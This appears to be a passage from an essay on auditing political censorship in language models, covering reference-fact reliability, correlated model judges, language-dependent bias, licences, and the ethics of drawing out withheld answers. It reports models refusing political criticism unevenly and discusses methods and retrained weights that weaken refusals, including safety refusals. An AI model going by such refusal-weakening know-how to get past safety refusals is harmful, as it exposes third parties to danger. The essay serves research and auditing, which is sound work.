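To judge whether an answer is true, researchers need reference facts to compare it with. Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer each of the 90 questions 20 times. They kept a claim as a reference fact only if it appeared in at least 3 of the 20 answers and passed a check by Gemini 3 Flash, which rated its confidence that the claim was correct.

Requiring a claim to appear in at least three of 20 answers removes rare inventions but not consistent mistakes. If GPT-4.1 mini makes a particular false claim in 30% of its answers, the claim has about a 96% chance of meeting this requirement. The requirement would also usually remove a true fact that the model mentions in only 5% of its answers, since that fact has less than an 8% chance of appearing three times. One of the reference facts is that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China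 in 1996. Even if all 20 answers gave that year, they could be repeating an error from the same training text.

The check by Gemini adds some protection, but Gemini was asked for a judgement and given no documents to consult. It also graded the final answers, so a mistake in its knowledge could affect both stages. GPT-4.1 mini's score of 91.8% at detecting untruthful answers depends partly on facts taken from its own earlier answers, which probably makes the model look somewhat better at this task than it is.

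*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model grading another model's answers marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. The grading models therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect because judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models that agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Under the usual formula for correlated votes, nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of about 0.44 provide only as much information as two independent judges.

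Documents are a better basis for checking answers. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) uses 31 facts on eight sensitive topics, checked against the BBC, Reuters and academic sources. It pairs them with false statements that a censored model would tend to prefer. An eight-billion-parameter model preferred the true statement that China had sent troops against protesters in 1989, but not the true statement that discussion of the massacre is censored in mainland China. The test is small, but anyone can check its answers without trusting another model.

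### American models as a reference

An American model's answers can depend on the language of the question too, so it may not be a neutral source for checking a Chinese model. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026, in Fortune) describes a comparison of answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. If the language made no difference, the figure would be about 50%.

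These figures come from *State media control influences large language models*, which used human judges as well as model judges. Nine people compared answers without knowing which language each came from, and rated the Chinese one as more favourable 75.3% of the time. To test a possible cause, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B further on 6,400 documents from state-coordinated media. When asked in Chinese, it then gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time.

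The researchers couldn't repeat this experiment on the commercial models, and in an article for Good Authority they acknowledge that none of their studies proves the case alone. A favourable answer may be accurate. But if an American and a Chinese model learned the same state-media account, it is only weak evidence for that account when they agree in Chinese.

Results from other studies differ on how general the effect is. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), all 11 models leaned further towards China in Mandarin than in English, and the shift was about seven times as large as the one for Portuguese. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found a shift towards China in only five of seven models, a result that was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). With so few models, even six out of seven would not have been significant, so this is weak evidence against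 an effect.

The 90 questions were in English, so this problem affects their reference facts less. An American model may not provide equally good reference facts for tests in Chinese.

### What a careful user should require

The most important check is against a source outside the model. Each name, date and number that matters should match a dated document, such as a court judgment, a news report from the time or a historian's work. Two news articles that copy the same agency report count as one source. Where good sources disagree, as they do about the number of deaths in June 1989, an answer should give a range, and a single exact figure is suspect.

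A user should also repeat the question in new conversations, with web search off, and keep every answer. A model that gives an answer only 55% of the time will still give it five times in a row in about one of every 20 sets of five, so five matching answers don't prove that the answer is stable. Even a stable answer can be wrong.

A control question shows what the elicitation method produces when the model has no withheld answer to recover. For example, the user could use the same method to ask about an invented activist with a plausible name and hometown. If the model supplies an arrest date and a prison sentence, its account of a real activist deserves little trust.

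Asking a matched question about another country tests whether the model is withholding selectively. Osmonbekov describes how Meta's Oversight Board gave ten models identical political requests about different countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism when the country had restrictive speech laws, and 14% when the country was freer. Without the 14% figure, the 34% could have reflected a general reluctance to write political criticism.

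Finally, a recovered answer should come with a record of the name and date of the weights that produced it, their precision, the chat template, the host and the elicitation method. The 8-bit copy of Perplexity's retrained 70B model refused questions about Taiwan and Tibet that the 16-bit copy answered, so a user could not have predicted the behaviour from the name alone.

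## When it is acceptable to draw out a withheld answer

A historian who gets a downloaded model to describe the killings of June 1989 learns something already available in libraries outside China. Someone who uses the same method to get instructions for making a poison could hurt other people. Most people would treat these requests differently, but it is harder to say exactly what separates them, because developers train both kinds of refusal in much the same way and some requests fall in between.

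### Reasons to seek withheld answers

One argument is that people have a right to public facts. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, and the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) applies it to language models. This argument is weak for a historian in Europe, who can read witness accounts and court records without a model's help. It is much stronger for people in China, who have fewer other sources but also take the greatest risk by asking.

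Elicitation can also help expose a developer's unannounced rules. Companies build products on other companies' models, so a hidden rule can affect people who don't know which model they are using. Asking the model about its rules is unreliable. In the Oversight Board's tests, some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, but then wrote a critical flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. As far as the Board could tell, no such policy existed.

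Comparing refusals was enough to reveal this double standard. Elicitation adds evidence that the model has the missing answer, which rules out ignorance as the explanation. Neither method proves that someone deliberately wrote a rule. The Board could not determine what caused the pattern it found. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the *Nature* study of state media found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

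In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy against companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the Commission's premise speculative and the Board's finding a real problem. Such a policy would also let a government agency decide what counts as a distortion, which is a good reason to have people outside government audit models.

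Another reason is to test whether a method can draw out answers that a model withholds. Researchers need a model that really withholds something, and answers they can check. Censored history meets both needs, as the comparison on 90 questions showed, and nobody is hurt when a method succeeds. If researchers used knowledge about weapons instead, every success would produce dangerous text. But a method developed on harmless history may also work on dangerous subjects.

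### Reasons for limits

Safety refusals protect people who have no part in the conversation. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, warn that governments and companies can misuse the methods behind these refusals, but oppose ending research on those methods. They argue that without safeguards, criminals and terrorists could more easily use models to harm people, and they cite reports of suicides linked to missing or faulty chatbot safeguards.

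They also describe a libertarian objection. On this view, adults should decide for themselves what to read, and nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for harmful content. Ways around a model's restrictions are then a kind of "freedom insurance", like the virtual private networks (VPNs) that people use to reach blocked websites.

The VPN comparison works well for the historian, who wants information that others have published but a government has blocked. It works less well for the poison. Unlike a word processor, a model can supply knowledge that its user lacks, by explaining a difficult step or correcting a mistake. An adult's right to take risks also doesn't extend to imposing them on neighbours.

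Local law is a weaker reason for limits. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in China has to follow the Interim Measures, but this does not oblige a historian in Germany to accept the model's refusal. The company also has some choice about what it does outside China. The Oversight Board points to United Nations principles under which companies facing conflicting demands should look for ways to honour human rights. A Chinese developer could, for example, publish less restricted weights abroad, or at least list the restrictions in the model's documentation. Ball and Hackemann expect commercial pressure against this, because training a separate version for each region is expensive and a company may find it easier to apply the strictest country's rules to everyone.

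Others can also reuse a published method. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train models against a published audit method so that later audits find less. They decided that public awareness mattered more, partly because their crawler's technique was already published. That is a good reason to publish another study that uses a known technique, but it gives less support to publishing a new technique, particularly one that would also work on safety refusals.

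### Separating political restrictions from safety refusals

Comparing a model with others, as Naseh and colleagues do, gives a useful first estimate. Rager and colleagues found that models refused similar requests about illegal activities but differed strongly on politics. A refusal found only in one developer's models is therefore worth investigating.

A withheld answer isn't necessarily political. In Rager and colleagues' crawls, DeepSeek-R1-70B refused requests about academic dishonesty and drug use, while Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. Under the comparison method, these refusals would count as local censorship, although they look more like ordinary caution that one developer has taken further than others.

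Agreement among developers does not prove that a refusal is justified either. The Oversight Board found that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI refused more often, on average, for countries with restrictive speech laws. ABC News reports that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Trump but not one criticising Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. If every reference model refused the same requests, the refusals would count as global censorship.

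Such refusals can have mixed reasons. Responses that advised against protesting in restrictive countries often mentioned the legal and physical danger to the user. That advice would be sensible for someone in Bangkok, but the Board sent its requests from Australia, where the same caution mainly spares a foreign government from criticism. The study used only seven questions and mostly measured whether models would write criticism or give opinions, so it is better evidence of uneven treatment than of withheld facts.

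Ball and Hackemann suggest judging a restriction by its effects on people's rights. They count a restriction as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge it. Hiding the 1989 killings clearly meets the first condition. The second is broad and could cover many ordinary commercial decisions that companies don't disclose. Ball and Hackemann also accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, and that researchers' own backgrounds affect their judgement.

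One test is what someone could do with an accurate answer. An accurate account of June 1989 lets a reader form an opinion about a government, while accurate instructions for a poison let the reader injure people without having to persuade anyone. The Chinese government might reply that the history is also dangerous because it could lead to unrest. Webster notes that "safety" and "security" are generally the same word in Mandarin, which makes it easy to present both refusals as protection. But if the only danger is that people will think worse of their government, the restriction suppresses the kind of speech that human rights law protects most strongly.

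This test doesn't settle every case. Incitement also works by changing people's minds, and the Oversight Board, which defends harsh political criticism, has found that companies should remove posts urging violence. The subject of a request isn't enough to decide a case either. A request for the home addresses of people who joined China's 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns is political, and the information might interest a historian, but a correct answer could send people to prison. A model should refuse that request, and nobody should try to get the answer out of it.

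### The same methods serve both

Ball and Hackemann, researchers at LMU Munich, argue that alignment methods are "purpose-agnostic". In LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), Ball warns that a model which reliably blocks dangerous content can also be made to block legitimate information.

Their paper also compares the stages at which a developer can do this. Filtering the training data takes the most resources but has the deepest effect. Later training takes fewer resources but can be undone. Hidden instructions or filters take few resources and are quick to change, but their effect is superficial. Most of the recoveries in the earlier cases were possible because the developer had relied on the later stages.

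China's internet regulator reportedly required companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A company that trains a model on such a list teaches it political restrictions and other refusals at the same time. Private owners can also control what a model says. When Elon Musk's company changed the hidden instructions of its chatbot Grok to suit his views, some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler.

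None of this proves that safety research has made censorship worse. China censored its internet long before language models existed, and as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, a government can ban a model it dislikes. Their concern is more convincing about the future. Political restrictions in today's models are often easy to weaken, but if developers learn to train refusals that nobody can get round, historians will lose access to withheld answers along with people who want to make poison. They therefore call for a variety of competing models and for tests of censorship that don't depend on the developer's cooperation.

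### Publishing an audit and releasing weights

General methods of weakening refusal affect safety refusals as well as political restrictions. Interpretic's edited Qwen model, for instance, refused slightly fewer harmful requests than the original.

An audit and a set of unrestricted weights therefore carry different risks. Readers of an audit learn which answers a model withholds and how often. Unrestricted weights give anyone a working tool for every subject the change affected, and the publisher can't recall or repair copies if a problem appears later.

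That doesn't rule out every retrained release. A developer can train on political questions alone, then compare how the old and new versions respond to harmful requests. Even narrow training can spread to other subjects, as it did in the small model that Naseh and colleagues trained on Taiwan. The developer should run the comparison on the quantised copies that people will use, since quantisation changed the behaviour of Perplexity's retrained model.

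Researchers can also choose how much of an audit to publish. The questions, scores and a general description of the method are enough for readers to understand the result. If the exact inputs would help people get past safety refusals, the researchers could share them only with others who want to repeat the work, though fewer people could then check the findings. Keeping the method secret would make no sense if it is as simple as asking the question in Farsi.

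In their ethical statement, Naseh and colleagues write that their methods for getting past R1's restrictions are "solely for research and auditing purposes" and not for evading safety protections. They also say they worked with open-weight models and public or machine-written questions, took care not to amplify misinformation, and drew no conclusions about the political issues themselves. They had removed unsafe questions from their collection, which does more to limit harm than a statement of intent. But readers can use the methods for other purposes, and the low cost that the paper presents as an advantage over retraining also helps people with worse aims.

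### Licences and terms of service

Where the model runs determines what a researcher may legally do. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and offers it both as downloadable weights and through its API. According to DeepSeek's model card for V4 (2026), the weights and code come under the MIT licence, while the company's platform terms govern the API. The MIT licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model as long as they keep the copyright notice, and it lists no forbidden uses.

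DeepSeek used to be more cautious. According to its licence FAQ, the MIT licence once covered only the code, and a custom licence covered the models. In the 2023 version of that custom licence, DeepSeek (2023) expressed concern about misuse and aimed at "open and responsible downstream use". Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, which is permissive like the MIT licence, but it hasn't used one licence for every Qwen model, so researchers should check the licence that comes with the particular weights.

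The law firm Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek* (2025) explains that someone who runs DeepSeek's weights on their own computer doesn't have to accept the app's terms or send the company any data. But few historians own a suitable computer. Even at 4 bits per weight, V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up about 800 gigabytes, and the smaller V4 Flash's 285 billion would take up about 143 gigabytes. Many people will instead rent space on the servers of another company, whose terms will apply.

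The terms for DeepSeek's own service are much stricter than its licence. DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026), updated on 27 March, allow academic research and give users whatever rights the company has in the answers. They don't list any political subject as forbidden, but users must promise that both their questions and the model's answers will comply with any applicable law, so someone who asks about Tiananmen takes responsibility for what the model writes.

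Other clauses in DeepSeek's terms could affect an audit. They forbid testing its systems for vulnerabilities without permission, trying to discover its underlying models, and "capturing, copying any content of the Services", including with automated tools. Read literally, the ban on capturing content might cover a screen recording of an answer before the service deletes it. The ban appears in a list of ways to steal data, so it is probably aimed mainly at bulk copying, and it is hard to reconcile with the permission for academic research. The separate terms for DeepSeek's Open Platform apply the same rules of conduct to API users.

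Other companies' terms leave similar doubts. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five banned some form of platform abuse, often including bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted uses connected with censorship. A researcher who uses one of their models to sort deleted Chinese articles may wonder whether studying censorship counts as taking part in it. Davidson and colleagues found that researchers often have to guess what a company means, and that the terms can change at any time.

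Breaking a company's terms isn't always wrong, especially when the terms would keep the public from learning about a hidden rule. But researchers don't need to risk breaking them if downloaded weights can answer their question. An audit of filters or deleted replies has to use the hosted service, and researchers should send few requests and avoid disrupting the service for others.

### People who could be harmed

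Users in China face the greatest personal risk. DeepSeek's terms allow it to review what users do, keep records of suspected illegal activity and report it to the authorities. Webster describes several layers of identity checks and surveillance of internet users there, and expects that the authorities could trace most attempts to reach a large audience. A researcher abroad shouldn't ask a student in Beijing to try sensitive questions on the app, even if the student is willing, because the student would take nearly all the risk for a result that someone outside China could often get from the weights.

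Published data can also identify people. Naseh and colleagues' collection consists mostly of posts from Reddit and Twitter. These were already public, but grouping them by forbidden subject makes them easier to find, and anyone can identify an author by searching for the exact wording. Paraphrasing the posts before publishing such a collection would protect people with family in China, with little loss to the research.

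People who study Chinese censorship sometimes hide their names. Amir Houmansadr, one of Naseh's co-authors, earlier published a paper on China's internet blocking with colleagues who used the pseudonyms Alice, Bob and Carol. Employees of the Chinese developers are less able to protect themselves. If a foreign newspaper shows that a public chatbot in China gives forbidden answers, the company may have to explain itself to regulators. It is unknown how often this causes trouble for individual employees. Researchers would reduce the risk by reporting results from downloaded weights instead of publicizing a gap in a service that is still running.

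This also affects whom a researcher should tell first. In computer security, researchers usually report a flaw to the company and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. That makes sense when a safety refusal fails, but reporting a gap in political censorship would help the company censor more thoroughly. If the company doesn't want the censorship, it may be glad to remove it, as Perplexity was.

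Researchers also have a duty to disclose errors in the answers they recover. DeepSeek's terms require anyone who publishes its output to check it and label it as AI-generated, which is good practice even for people who never accepted the terms. In Naseh and colleagues' test, R1 1776 invented a biography of Qin Yongmin that called him a co-author of Charter 08, while the original R1 described him only as a signatory. Liu Xiaobo went to prison partly for helping to write that manifesto, so presenting such a claim as a fact that censors had hidden could seriously harm a living person.

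### Legal protection for researchers

In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would stop seeking criminal charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, which gives some protection to researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that research on AI safety and trustworthiness lacks comparable protection, and that researchers whose requests go unanswered must either keep waiting or risk losing their accounts.

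In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor", a promise by companies not to punish good-faith independent evaluation. The Federation of American Scientists argued that researchers doing such work risked bans or legal action under existing terms of service.

Progress since then has been limited. The US Copyright Office said that some common techniques may not violate the law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that this is not an exemption and other techniques could still be illegal. Recent US state laws and bills on advanced AI regulate large developers and create no new offences for researchers, but they don't provide a safe harbor either.

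Companies can offer protection voluntarily. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as a shared standard for authorising and protecting people who test AI systems. CyberScoop reports that it also covers unintended behaviour that can affect security. The standard protects researchers only if a company adopts it, and it is unclear whether an audit of political censorship would qualify.

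Davidson and colleagues note that DeepSeek's terms require disputes to be resolved in Hangzhou, so American protections would do little for someone in a dispute with the company. The lack of a safe harbor matters less for work on downloaded weights, since there is no account to lose and no company server to access.

### Two requests on the same computer

Suppose a historian in the Netherlands downloads V4 Flash to find out what answers students get from it about June 1989. She first gets a paragraph giving the official account. When she asks again after some unrelated conversation, she gets a description of the protests and the killings. The licence allows this, no one in China took part, and the facts are already public. An archive would have been a better source if she only wanted to know what happened, but she couldn't have used it to find out that the model can produce an account it normally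 withholds.

She should publish the official paragraph along with the recovered answer and report how often each appeared. She should correct any mistakes and leave out unconfirmed claims about living people. If the recovered answer includes the name of a soldier who supposedly fired on the crowd, for example, she shouldn't repeat the name without a reliable independent source.

Now suppose someone uses the same copy of the model to ask how to make a toxic gas. It is wrong to try to get past the refusal, even though the licence still allows it and no company can see the question, because a correct answer would help the person injure others who never agreed to the risk. The fact that the information is already online is a weak defence, because a model can gather scattered details and answer follow-up questions. The chance that the answer may be wrong is no excuse either, since faulty instructions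 could kill the person who follows them or someone next door.

A safety researcher may have a good reason to test whether the refusal holds. They can work with the developer under agreed rules, count refusals without publishing any instructions, and stop as soon as they know whether the model will comply. The historian's question is a much safer test for comparing elicitation methods.
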